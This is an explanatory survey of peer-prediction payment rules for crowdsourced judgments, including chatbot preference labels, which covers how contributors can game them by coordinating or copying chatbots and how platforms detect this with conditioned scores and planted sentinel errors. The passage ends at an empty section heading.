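When a question has no known answer and no later outcome to check against, a platform can score contributors by comparing their reports. Economists call this peer prediction. In its simplest form, two people judge the same item and earn money if they agree, which mostly encourages them to guess the popular answer. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's answers are safe, and careful contributors judge each one correctly 80% of the time. Two careful contributors then agree on 68% of the answers. Someone who marks everything "safe" without reading agrees with a careful contributor 74% of the time, and so earns more than careful contributors do.

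### Predicting what a peer will report

In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed paying people for how well their reports predict someone else's. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) illustrates the idea with a customer, Alice, who has hired a plumber. Four plumbers in five are good and satisfy 90% of their customers, while bad ones satisfy 15%. If Alice is satisfied, her plumber is probably good, and the plumber's next customer has an 87% chance of being satisfied too. If she isn't, the chance is 39%.

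The platform also knows these numbers. It uses them to turn Alice's report into a forecast about another customer, then pays her for the forecast's accuracy under a proper scoring rule. If the rule pays a dollar minus the squared error, a dissatisfied Alice expects 76 cents for saying so and 53 cents for claiming to be satisfied. She expects more for the honest report because it makes the platform's forecast the same as her own.

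This works only if Alice can learn something from what she saw about the report she is scored against. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using language models for economic theory, describes a scheme for honest grading that couldn't reward honesty because it scored graders against a number constructed to be independent of what they had seen. The platform and the customers also have to agree on every probability in the example, which is a demanding assumption when the items are new chatbot answers.

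Even then, honesty is Alice's best choice only if the other customers are honest. If everyone always reports being satisfied, the 87% forecast always comes true and each person earns 98 cents, versus an average of 86 cents for honest reports. This is called an uninformative equilibrium because the reports contain no information, yet no one can gain by behaving differently alone. Jurca and Faltings showed that when a rule for yes-or-no reports compares each person with only one other, at least one dishonest equilibrium always pays better than honesty. They propose comparing each report with several others and paying most for agreeing with all but one of them, since even a good plumber sometimes disappoints someone.

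### Answers that are more common than people expected

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) doesn't require the platform to know the probabilities. Contributors give their own answer and also predict how many people will give each answer. An answer then earns

log(actual share / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. Contributors earn a further amount for accurate predictions. Suppose 30% of people prefer answer B, and the average prediction was 20%. Everyone who chose B scores 0.41. Answer A, with 70% against a predicted 80%, scores −0.13, even though it is more popular.

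The rule relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who prefers B will usually expect B to be more common than other people expect, so they will expect its actual share to exceed the average prediction.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, point out that the guarantee holds only if very many people answer each question. A platform that buys three labels per pair doesn't have enough. A later version works for small groups, but people can earn the maximum by all giving the same answer.

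### Agreement on the same item, minus agreement across items

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays a contributor for agreeing with a peer on the same item, then subtracts how often the two would agree by chance, which the platform estimates from their answers to different items. The rule doesn't require predictions or a large number of contributors.

Take two people who are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no items, half of which are truly "yes". They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

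0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The two people's answers match 68% of the time on the same item and 50% of the time on different items, so each expects a score of 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. Someone who guesses matches the peer half the time in both cases and scores 0 on average. If both people always answer "yes", their answers always match in both cases, and they also score 0.

The main idea of the proof fits in one line. Let k measure how closely a person's reports follow what they saw: 1 for honest reports, 0 for reports that ignore the item, and −1 for always reporting the opposite. In the example,

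expected score = 0.18 × k₁ × k₂

A contributor whose peer reports honestly does best by reporting honestly too. No combination of strategies beats both people being honest, though both reporting the opposite of what they believe does equally well. That would take unusual collusion, which a few golden questions (questions with known answers) would expose.

With a share π of true "yes" items and accuracies a and b, the score for honest reports becomes

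2π(1 − π)(2a − 1)(2b − 1)

For the chatbot answers that are 90% safe, careful reading earns only 0.065 points per item, while marking everything "safe" earns nothing. The rule therefore removes the reward for laziness, but the small reward for care means the platform has to pay more for each point. If reading an item costs a contributor 50 cents of effort, the platform has to pay at least $2.78 per point in the balanced example and about $7.70 for the chatbot answers.

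Preference labels are balanced if the platform puts the two answers in random order. In the earlier example where careful people split about 72 to 28 on every pair, the expected score is about 0.1, so the platform has to pay $5 a point to cover the 50 cents. Someone who reads 100 pairs would earn $50 on average, with a standard deviation of about $24. A peer's label is as noisy a standard as the expert's was in that example, but it costs nothing extra if the platform already planned to collect several labels per pair.

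*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) extended the rule to questions with more than two answers. The extended rule, called correlated agreement, counts two reports as agreeing if that pair of answers occurs more often on the same item than across different items. On a five-point scale, a 4 and a 5 might count as agreement. Contributors can't earn more in any equilibrium than when everyone reports honestly, and they earn strictly less by answering without looking at the item. The platform needs to know which pairs count as agreement, but it can learn this from enough reports.

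However, honesty isn't always strictly better than every alternative. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), it is strictly better if no two answers have the same pattern of agreement with the others. If the answers 4 and 5 have the same pattern, for example, contributors have no financial reason to distinguish between them.

These proofs require the items to be interchangeable before anyone judges them, so that agreement across items fairly estimates agreement by chance. They also require contributors to be better than chance, to make unrelated errors, and to notice only one thing about each item, the quality the platform wants judged.

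Even under these assumptions, there is still an equilibrium in which nobody reads, because if the peer is guessing, k₂ is 0 and reading earns nothing. Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that this equilibrium essentially disappears if there is any chance that the peer is a trusted contributor who reads and reports honestly. But the reward has to cover the effort of reading. If one peer in ten is trusted and the rest guess, reading adds only 0.018 to the expected score, so a platform would have to offer about $28 per point to compensate for 50 cents of effort.

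### What people do under these rules

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled experiment on whether people choose the honest equilibrium. On Mechanical Turk, groups of three or four took the role of children who had each received a sweet from the same house. One type of house gave M&M's 20% of the time and gummy bears otherwise, and the other gave M&M's 70% of the time. Each round, players told a clown which sweet they had, and he paid them according to everyone's claims. Players stayed in the same group for 20 or 30 rounds and could see a summary of the others' earlier claims.

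Gao, Mao and colleagues tested four versions of the rule that Jurca and Faltings had developed from Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's.

| Rule | Honest play earns | Coordinated claims earn | Games ending in coordination | Games ending in honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pays, M&M's most | $0.91 | $1.50 | 46% | about 5% at most |
| Matching pays the same for both sweets | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% | under 4% |
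| Players gain by breaking a unanimous claim | $0.90 | $1.50 for three players, $0.90 for the fourth | under 5% | none |
| Unanimous claims pay badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | under 2% | none |

In the second version, players settled on gummy bears, the more common sweet, and some said in the exit survey that they had done so deliberately. The last two versions stopped most of the coordination but didn't make people honest. More than half of the players in the third version answered almost at random, perhaps because they couldn't work out what the rule rewarded.

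When a different group played alone for a flat 90 cents a round, two thirds were honest throughout, compared with only about 15% in the first version. Peer prediction seems to have led people to treat a simple question as a game.

Honesty took these players no extra effort, because they only had to report a sweet they had already seen. A flat payment would do much less to persuade someone to read two long legal answers. The instructions also made clear that misreporting was acceptable, and the experiment did not test correlated agreement, under which unanimous claims earn nothing. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) proves that people will converge on honesty under correlated agreement with yes-or-no reports if they adjust their behaviour by trial and error in certain ways, but people may not actually learn in those ways.

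Other trials have gone better. In a 2012 survey by John and colleagues, cited by Gao, Mao and colleagues, psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when the Bayesian truth serum determined their reward. Garcin and Faltings (2014) found in *Swissnoise* that peer prediction performed about as well as prediction markets in public online polls.

Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 such rules and concluded that the evidence for them is too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet. He blames the rules' complexity, since people can't respond to an incentive they don't understand. One of the more promising results in his review comes from Karger and colleagues, who recruited 1,284 people for ten forecasting tasks. Those who expected to earn the most by predicting a proven group's forecasts were more accurate than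 those whose pay didn't depend on their answers. This method is easy to explain, but it is closer to checking work against experts than to scoring peers.

### Shortcuts that everyone can see

The assumption that people notice only one thing about an item is the weakest part of the theory. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, give an example of essay grading in which half the essays have good content, half have good writing and half are long. A grader who reads for content judges it correctly 70% of the time. Grammar and style are easier, at 90%, and anyone can see the length. Under correlated agreement, the expected score depends on what all the graders look at:

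| What everyone judges | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Content | 0.08 |
| Writing | 0.32 |
| Length | 0.50 |

Graders who all judge essays by length earn six times as much as graders who all judge them by content. They don't need to talk to one another, and their reports vary from essay to essay just as honest ones would. Annotators could do the same with preference labels by all picking the longer answer, and using the same chatbot would make it even easier to coordinate.

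Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that a rule can't guarantee that honest, careful reporting will always be the best-paid equilibrium if it uses only contributors' reports and doesn't rely on knowing how their observations are distributed. Such a rule rewards whatever people agree on, whether that is content or length.

They then compared two ways of using a limited number of reports from trusted graders, such as teaching assistants. The first scores some reports against a trusted grader's and the rest against peers'. The second uses the same kind of spot checks but pays a flat amount for all other reports. The second has a stronger guarantee because each contributor's pay doesn't depend on what the others do. Surprisingly, it also needs fewer trusted reports than the first to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium,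 at least with every suitable peer scheme they knew of.

To see why, suppose that in the essay example each point is worth $10, reading an essay takes effort worth 20 cents, and length is the only shortcut. Honest graders earn 80 cents per essay, or 60 cents after subtracting effort, while graders who coordinate on length earn $5 whenever their peers determine the score. Under the hybrid, a trusted grader who is as accurate as the honest graders would have to check 88% of the essays before honesty paid better. If unchecked essays earn flat pay instead, grading by length earns nothing extra, and reading is worth the effort once the trusted grader checks 25% of the essays.

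Checking a quarter of the work is still expensive. A platform could check less and make more pay depend on each check, but then pay would depend heavily on a few checks, and Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown assume that people don't mind risk. Their approach has some practical support, since Wright and colleagues found that a system of this kind worked well over three years in a large class.

Spot checks don't rule out every shortcut either. In Kong and Schoenebeck's example, good writing accompanies good content 80% of the time. A grader who looks only at the writing gets the content right 74% of the time, more often than a grader who reads for content, so even a trusted grader's checks would reward this shortcut. The platform might not mind this for a single report. But if it averages many reports based only on the writing, it will never judge more than about 80% of the essays correctly, whereas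 the average of many careful readings gets close to 100%.

### When pay isn't proportional to the score

Most of these rules also assume that contributors want the highest average score. A platform that pays a bonus above a cutoff, or rehires only its top scorers, gives them a different aim. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows that such incentives can make lying worthwhile.

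One of the rules they examine, the peer truth serum, gives more points for agreeing on a rare answer. In the chatbot example, careful people mark 74% of answers "safe" and 26% "unsafe", so agreeing on "safe" earns 1/0.74, or 1.35 points, and agreeing on "unsafe" earns 3.85. Honest reports average 1.17 points per item, while always answering "unsafe" averages 1. But someone who always answers "unsafe" has a 26% chance of the top score on an item, compared with 10% for someone who reports honestly, so lying is the better choice if only the top score brings a bonus.

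Zhang and colleagues therefore require that honesty give a contributor at least as good a chance as any other strategy of reaching every possible score. Anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one then does best by being honest, however the platform turns scores into money. The simple way to achieve this is a lottery, in which the platform converts the score into a probability of winning a fixed prize. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser had already suggested this for people who dislike risk. However, a lottery adds a lot of luck. If scores run from −1 to 1, someone who scores 0.18 wins 59% of the time and someone who scores 0 wins 50% of the time. Splitting the work into batches with a smaller lottery for each reduces the luck but doesn't remove it.

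Their own rule, enforced agreement, works for yes-or-no questions. The platform decides in advance how many of each answer a contributor's reports should contain, such as 50 of each in 100. If someone marks 74 items "safe", the platform changes 24 of those at random to "unsafe" and then pays for simple agreement with a peer. Contributors gain nothing by overusing the popular answer, because the platform turns the excess into random errors. Zhang and colleagues found that, among the rules that meet their requirement, this one usually responded best to differences in effort. With more than two possible answers, it protects only the average score. It also protects only against one person lying while the others are honest, so Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown's objection still applies.

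### Rules for preference labels

Comparisons between several answers to the same prompt aren't interchangeable, because if A beats B and B beats C, A will probably beat C. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) bases a payment on this connection. A contributor compares A with B, one peer compares C with B, and another compares C with A. If the contributor prefers A, C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. So a contributor who chooses A earns a dollar if the first peer prefers C to B, and loses a dollar if the second prefers C to A. A contributor who chooses B earns a dollar if the first peer prefers B to C, and loses a dollar if the second prefers A to C.

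Suppose every ranking of the three answers is equally likely and each comparison is 80% accurate. Contributors then earn 12 cents on average for honest labels and lose 12 cents for dishonest ones. If everyone picks the answer on the left, everyone earns nothing. Chen, Feng and Yu proved that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy pays more. But if everyone picks the longer answer, they earn 33 cents.

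The researchers tested the rule on existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 women, chosen for their similar age and background to avoid large differences in taste. More than 75% of the women would have earned a positive amount, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. None of them had been paid under the rule, so the test does not show that it would make anyone more honest.

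*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler payment for contributors who rank several answers. They gain a point for each pair of answers they put in the same order as a peer and lose one for each pair they put in the opposite order. Honesty gives them the best chance of reaching any given score, as Zhang and colleagues require, even if contributors differ in accuracy.

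The platform can also shuffle and rephrase the answers for each person, which prevents contributors from agreeing on a fixed ranking in advance. Contributors could still tell which answer is longest, unless the rephrasing also evened out the lengths. Chen, Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their rule would work less well when people can coordinate on something other than quality.

Neither of these papers deals fully with effort, which is the reason for paying by results in the first place. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, put it at the centre of their model. A contributor chooses how hard to work as well as whether to report honestly, and the model of preferences matches the one that developers use to fit reward models. Manyika and colleagues want a payment rule to meet three conditions:

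- Uninformed equilibrium incompatibility, which seems to mean that answering without reading shouldn't be an equilibrium.
- ω-Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility, a version of the requirement that honesty be the best choice when others are honest. The abstract doesn't define ω.
- Effort competitiveness, which presumably means that working harder should pay.

They propose a family of rules called Acyclic Peer Agreement. Judging by the name, these rules seem to reward agreement between peers and rely on the fact that consistent preferences contain no cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Chen, Feng and Yu's payment has a similar basis, since maximising it also maximises the chance that the three labels contain no cycle.

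Acyclic Peer Agreement remains a proposal. The abstract describes it as a framework "which we hope to prove" meets the three conditions, and Manyika and colleagues don't appear to have published the proofs since. The first condition looks especially difficult because earlier work found that uninformative equilibria are unavoidable in general when a rule compares reports only with one another. A proof would therefore need either a weaker definition or some outside information.

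### When the expert is in the minority

Peer prediction can discourage the experts a platform most wants to hear from. Kong and Schoenebeck give the example of asking which American state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. An expert who is paid for agreeing with others would expect to earn more by answering Florida.

The same could easily happen with preference labels. Suppose answer A is fluent but misstates the law, and answer B is dull but correct. One contributor in ten is a lawyer who notices the mistake, and 80% of the others prefer A. A lawyer who chooses B agrees with a randomly chosen peer 28% of the time and scores −0.22 under correlated agreement, while choosing A would score 0.22. Subtracting chance agreement doesn't help, because the lawyer knows most people will get this item wrong. Lawyers can still earn good money overall if such items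 are rare, but they would earn more by hiding what they know on the items the platform hired them to judge.

Expertise can also disappear in less obvious ways. In Lehmann's example, someone labelling a photograph recognises an Iberian lynx but writes "lynx" because they expect others to. The label is correct, but the platform loses the detail that only the expert could supply.

The Bayesian truth serum does better here because it rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose a fifth of people answer Maine. They know that most people will say Florida, so they predict 20% for Maine, while everyone else predicts 5%. The average prediction is about 7%, so Maine scores 1.1 and Florida scores −0.1. But the rule still needs many respondents, and an unusual answer will no longer be surprisingly common if non-experts have heard that experts favour it.

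Kong and Schoenebeck also rely on experts knowing what other people think. They ask contributors for their own judgement and, optionally, for the one that someone with less knowledge or effort would reach. A grader might report that an essay's content is poor, but that its grammar would lead a hurried reader to call it good. The platform can then pay for what the judgement of content adds beyond grammar, so that careful reading earns more than a shortcut. The platform must know in advance which kinds of judgement build on which, or collect enough reports to work it out.

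A simpler solution is to compare experts only with other experts. In the example of the misstated law, a second lawyer would also choose B. But the platform has to identify the lawyers first and pay at least two of them for each item, and a small group of specialists may share blind spots.

None of this helps people whose minority view is a matter of taste. Chen, Feng and Yu warn that their rule may fail when preferences are polarised, as when some people want the newest features in a phone and others want it to be cheap and easy to use. If both peers who determine someone's pay come from the other group, that person may do better by misreporting. The platform could compare people only within their own group, but it would have to know the groups beforehand, and on a political question the groups may be what it was trying to find out.

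## Contributors who let a chatbot do the work

Contributors no longer need a visible shortcut such as length to agree with one another, because they can all ask the same chatbot.

### How common it is

The evidence closest to alignment work comes from contractors who train OpenAI's models. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor told Cox that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". That doesn't give a rate, and nobody knows how many used AI without being caught. Mercor, which employed two of the people Cox interviewed, says it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

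An internal document tells reviewers of contractors' work not to use AI detection software, which it calls unreliable. Reviewers instead look for signs such as repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and they must not tell contractors what made them suspicious. Withholding the reasons makes cheating harder to hide, but it leaves honest contractors with no way to answer an accusation.

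Surveys provide firmer numbers, though for a different kind of work. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey with written answers in July and August 2025 and recorded when people copied and pasted. They suspected 8% of 50 people on Prolific of using a chatbot, compared with 83.7% of 49 people on Mechanical Turk. All participants had approval ratings above 98%, so requiring a good record did not keep suspected chatbot users out. Some of the Mechanical Turk figure may reflect organised fraud, since 41% of participants there had closely related internet addresses. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants the same summer and found a similar rate, about 9%. Both studies were done before AI agents that can fill in a web form by themselves were widely available, so current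 rates may be higher.

Older estimates for Prolific were often higher. Stanford's business school describes a survey in which nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users admitted using chatbots. But that survey asked whether they had ever used one for survey work, so the result is compatible with 8% or 9% doing so in a single survey. For Mechanical Turk, a 2023 study by Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of workers used chatbots to summarise text.

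Attempts to stop contributors from using chatbots have had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants not to use AI, the number suspected of using it fell from four in 50 to none, which could be chance. On Mechanical Turk, they blocked copying and pasting, but at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use a chatbot. About 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question, though the two groups may overlap.

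Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a test in which Prolific's own detection tool did much better, catching all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and flagging none of the 124 completed by people. The lead researcher works for Prolific, and the test doesn't show whether the tool would catch a person who copies a few answers from another window. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowds said they had seen chatbot responses, but only five of those 44 had used automated detectors.

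Preference labels are even harder to police, because they contain no prose to examine and no pasted text. A contributor can ask a chatbot which answer is better and click on that one. Golden questions may not help. In the keystroke study, the people suspected of cheating outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, so a bonus for correct answers would have favored them.

### Why agreement scores reward copying

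Correlated agreement, the rule that subtracts chance agreement, also fails here. In the earlier balanced example, two honest contributors who are each right 80% of the time score 0.18. Two people who copy the same chatbot always match on the same item and match half the time on different items, so each scores

1 − 0.5 = 0.5

This is true whether or not the chatbot is right. Copying can also be rewarded when everyone else is honest. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to people's mistakes, a lone copier matches an honest peer on 74% of items and scores 0.24.

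Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, correct the peer-agreement score by having the platform run a chatbot on the same items and group them by the chatbot's answer. A contributor gains a point if their answer to an item matches a peer's, and loses a point if it matches that peer's answer to a different item in the same group. The final score is the average across groups, weighted by size.

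Suppose the chatbot is right 80% of the time, and consider only the items it marked "yes". A copier marked all of them "yes" too, and so agrees with any peer just as often on different items as on the same one. The copier's score is zero. Honest contributors still earn something, because the chatbot was wrong about a fifth of these items and careful readers tend to agree on which ones. Their expected score is

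2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.115

One contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose responses at random and sometimes deliberately picked the worst one. If peers are honest, the rule scores random choices at zero on average and deliberately bad ones below zero.

### What the repair assumes

Real chatbots don't always give the same answer twice. Suppose this chatbot has a usual answer to each item, which is right 80% of the time, but gives it on only 90% of attempts. The platform's run then differs from the contributors' runs on some items, so the agreement between copiers no longer cancels completely. Two honest contributors still score slightly higher than two copiers, 0.14 to 0.12. Without the repair, the copiers would have scored 0.32.

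Zhang and colleagues therefore prove two guarantees. The first rules out any kind of cheating, up to a small error, but it needs strong assumptions. The answer from a contributor's chatbot must add almost no information about the right answer beyond what the platform's own chatbot provides, and two contributors' chatbots must show almost no agreement beyond what the platform's chatbot's answer explains.

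The second guarantee covers only what Zhang and colleagues call naive strategies, in which people read some items and copy or guess on the rest. It needs a weaker assumption, that after allowing for the platform's chatbot, two careful people's answers are more closely related than the answers of two chatbots or of a chatbot and a person. The guarantee holds because a naive strategy is a mixture of reading and not reading, so it can't beat the best of three cases: both people read, both copy, or one reads and the other copies. Under the assumption, the best case is the one in which both read.

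The researchers tested these assumptions on two datasets. In one, Mechanical Turk workers had marked 3,459 social media comments as hateful, offensive or toxic. The other contained 10,461 comparisons between chatbot answers, each judged by two ordinary labelers and two experts. The researchers ran GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small open models three times on every item. One run stood in for the platform, and the other two for contributors who copied from a chatbot.

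The strong assumptions mostly failed, because chatbots' answers remained related even after this adjustment. The weaker assumption held up well when the platform and the copier used the same model. Across four types of label and 25 pairings of models, two people's answers were more closely related than two chatbots' answers in 99 of 100 cases.

The exception is worrying because it involved preference labels and GPT-4, the strongest of the five models. Two runs of GPT-4 had a relatedness score of 0.256, compared with 0.225 for two people. Someone who copied GPT-4 would still lose when scored against honest people, so the method can work while copiers are a minority. But if most contributors copied GPT-4, copying would pay better than doing the work honestly. All five models are now old, and newer ones may give more consistent answers.

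### How well it finds copiers

To test detection, Zhang and colleagues replaced some real labelers with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied a chatbot, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% nearly always gave the most common label. The table covers preference labels and shows the chance that a randomly chosen original labeler scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip.

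| Chatbot that copiers used | Correlated agreement | Estimating each person's error rates | Conditioned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Gemma | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Mistral | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Phi | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The conditioned score did much better against people who copied GPT-4, the model here that a sensible cheater would have chosen. Against copiers of the other four models, an older statistical method that estimates each labeler's error rates did as well or better. Copiers of a weak chatbot stand out anyway because they often disagree with everyone else. The conditioned score's main advantage is that it rarely fails badly. In the worst tenth of trials with GPT-4 copiers, correlated agreement scored 0.43 or less, so it tended to rank cheaters above honest people. The corresponding figure for the conditioned score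 was 0.77.

Even 0.85 is too low to justify firing contributors automatically. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that wrongly flags 10% of honest contributors catches about 57% of cheaters. That is good enough for deciding whose work to review more closely. The true accuracy may be somewhat higher, since some of the original labelers may have been cheating too.

In nearly all of the tests, the score beat correlated agreement even when the platform ran the chatbot on only half the items. If the platform doesn't know which chatbot people use, it can calculate the score once for each likely model and keep the lowest result. This worked when contributors copied from either of two models and the platform ran both.

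More elaborate cheating is harder to stop. Suppose contributors read each item, consult the chatbot, and report "yes" if either they or the chatbot would. Zhang and colleagues constructed a case in which two people who do this earn more than two honest ones, by about 14% in one version. They conclude that detecting such strategies may take many known answers. However, this strategy saves no effort, since contributors still read every item, so people who simply copy the chatbot are probably the more common problem.

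A more basic limit is that the score rewards only what people know and the chatbot doesn't. If chatbots become much better than people at a task, the remaining agreement may reflect people's shared mistakes. Even before that, the reward for reading shrinks. In the example, honest contributors who are right 80% of the time see their score fall from 0.115 to 0.007 as the chatbot's accuracy rises from 80% to 99%. If reading an item takes 50 cents' worth of effort, the platform has to raise its pay from about $4.30 a point to about $70.

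### When the platform supplies the chatbot

Many platforms deliberately give contributors an AI assistant that suggests labels for them to check. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows that the same problem then arises for any pay based on accuracy.

In their model, the assistant is wrong with probability p. A contributor chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, which costs c(e), and corrects each of the assistant's errors with probability q(e). The submitted answer is right with probability

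1 − p(1 − q(e))

Suppose the platform pays R for each correct answer. Effort makes a difference only when the assistant is wrong, so a contributor who cares about average pay stops adding effort when

R × p × q′(e) = c′(e)

Here q′(e) is the extra chance of correcting an error from slightly more effort, and c′(e) is the extra cost. If effort costs e²/2 dollars and corrects errors with probability e, the condition becomes e = R × p. If the assistant is wrong 1% of the time and the platform wants contributors to correct half of the assistant's errors, it has to pay $50 per correct item. That level of effort costs a contributor 12.5 cents per item, and someone who accepted every suggestion unread would still collect $49.50 per item on average.

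The better the AI, the more it costs to make anyone check its work, which Bastani and Cachon called the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. Yin and colleagues prove that pay which rises linearly with accuracy must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. Golden questions drawn from the ordinary items don't solve the problem, because the AI gets nearly all of them right. If the AI has a 1% error rate, someone who submits its answers without reading anything passes 20 golden questions in a row 82% of the time.

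They also prove that pay must grow without limit under every rule that rewards observed accuracy, including bonuses with a pass mark. For people who care only about average pay, the minimum pay grows in proportion to log(1/p), which is slower than 1/p. As the accuracy x of the submitted work approaches 1, each further gain in accuracy takes more checking, so pay has to rise with x at a rate of at least a constant times 1/(1 − x). Adding up those increases gives the logarithm.

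This second proof assumes that a single pay rule must keep people working at every error rate. A platform that knows the error rate can pay much less by adjusting the rule. In the example, paying $82 for a batch of 100 items only if every answer is right also leads people to catch half of the errors, at an average cost of 50 cents an item instead of $50. But the platform has to know the right answers to all 100 items, and each time the error rate falls by a factor of ten, it has to check ten times as many items to keep the cost down. A contributor who does exactly what the platform wants also loses the whole bonus 39% of the time.

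The result also depends on pay never being negative. In theory, contributors could pay $49.50 for the right to check each item and earn it back by being accurate, but most contributors can't afford even less extreme deposits.

There is little direct evidence on how people respond. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking bonus didn't improve accuracy among people with an AI assistant. This fits the theory, but the high pass mark could also explain it.

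### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues' remedy is the sentinel task, an item on which the platform knows that the assistant's suggestion is wrong. The platform makes a random share ρ (rho) of the items sentinels, and pays a bonus b for each one that a contributor corrects. Contributors who can't tell which items are sentinels have to check them all, and they choose their effort so that

ρ × b × q′(e) = c′(e)

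The assistant's error rate no longer appears. In the same example, effort is now ρ × b, so sentinels on 5% of items with a $10 bonus lead people to catch half of all errors. They collect the bonus on half of the sentinels, which costs the platform

0.05 × $10 × 0.5 = $0.25 per item

| Assistant's error rate | Accuracy pay per correct item | Sentinel bonuses per item |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | $0.25 |
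| 1% | $50 | $0.25 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $0.25 |

The platform could plant errors in only 1% of items and pay $50 for each correction. Over 100 items, the average bonus would still be $25, but the standard deviation would rise from about $16 to about $35, so pay would depend more on luck. Using more sentinels wastes contributors' time on items whose answers the platform already knows. Yin and colleagues' formula puts the best share of sentinels at about 9% for a platform that wants to estimate an average, pays $1 an item plus a $10 bonus, and can make sentinels for free.

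The scheme was tested by simulating workers on two existing datasets, one about Americans' approval of Biden's and Trump's messages after the 2020 election and the other about proteins. To give equally precise estimates, it needed about 80% less money on the first and 70% less on the second than alternatives that paid enough for workers to catch 80% of the assistant's errors. No real people took part, so these savings depend on how well the model's effort formula describes real workers. The scheme still gave more precise estimates than the alternatives when the simulated workers put in only 25% to 75% of the effort the platform expected.

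The model assumes that contributors never change a correct suggestion, which leaves out a simple way to cheat. With yes-or-no labels, someone could reverse every suggestion without reading anything, collect the bonus on every sentinel and earn 50 cents an item. An honest contributor earns 25 cents and spends half of that on effort. The platform can fix this by adding an equal number of golden questions on which the assistant is right, and also paying $10 for each correct answer to those. Accepting or reversing every suggestion would then earn 50 cents an item, while checking them would earn 62.5 cents after effort. The bonuses would cost the platform 75 cents an item, which is still far below $50.

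### Whether contributors can spot sentinels

A platform can make a sentinel by altering the assistant's suggestion or by reusing a real mistake that someone has already corrected. Altered suggestions are easy to produce in large numbers, but they may look unnatural. Real mistakes are more convincing, but the supply is limited. Contributors might also recognise the ones that come up often, as they can with golden questions.

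Yin and colleagues argue that contributors who recognize some of the sentinels have a weaker incentive to work, but still have one. Its strength depends on how likely they think it is that an ordinary item is a sentinel. If that belief falls from 5% to 4%, effort in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.4. In their simulations, a drop of one-fifth made the estimates somewhat less precise, but the scheme still beat the alternatives. It fails completely only if contributors can identify every sentinel before doing any work.

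But recognition can make the sentinel results badly misleading well before that point. Suppose contributors recognise 80% of the sentinels. Only about 1% of the remaining items are sentinels, so contributors put little effort into those items and catch about 10% of the assistant's real errors. They correct all the sentinels they recognise and a tenth of the others, so the platform sees them correct 82% of sentinels and would conclude that they were checking carefully.

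Contributors may find it easiest to spot altered suggestions by using a second chatbot. They can paste each item into it and look closely only when its answer differs from the assistant's. If the second chatbot is right 99% of the time, this will reveal nearly every planted error. The assistant's real mistakes are a better test of whether contributors are checking its suggestions, provided that other popular chatbots make the same mistakes. But such mistakes should become harder to find as chatbots improve, and on matters of taste the platform can't establish that a suggestion is wrong.

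### Keeping planted errors out of the data

If errors are planted in 5% of items and contributors catch half of them, 2.5% of all items are left with planted wrong answers, about five times as many as have the assistant's own surviving errors. If the platform trained on everything, the error rate in its training data would rise from 0.5% to about 3%.

The platform knows which items are sentinels, so it can remove them or restore the right answers. Yin and colleagues' estimator leaves them out and gives the remaining human labels slightly more weight to compensate. This works if sentinels are chosen at random. If the platform picks items that are difficult for the assistant, removing them discards a disproportionate share of the hard cases, and keeping them makes the data harder than the work it is supposed to represent.

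The estimator also scales up the corrections people make to allow for the errors they miss. If they catch half the errors, it counts each correction twice. A platform that measured the catch rate with sentinels that people recognise would overestimate it. In the example, the platform would use 82% when the true rate on real errors was about 10%, so it would adjust for only about an eighth of the assistant's errors.

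## Giving more weight to contributors who prove accurate

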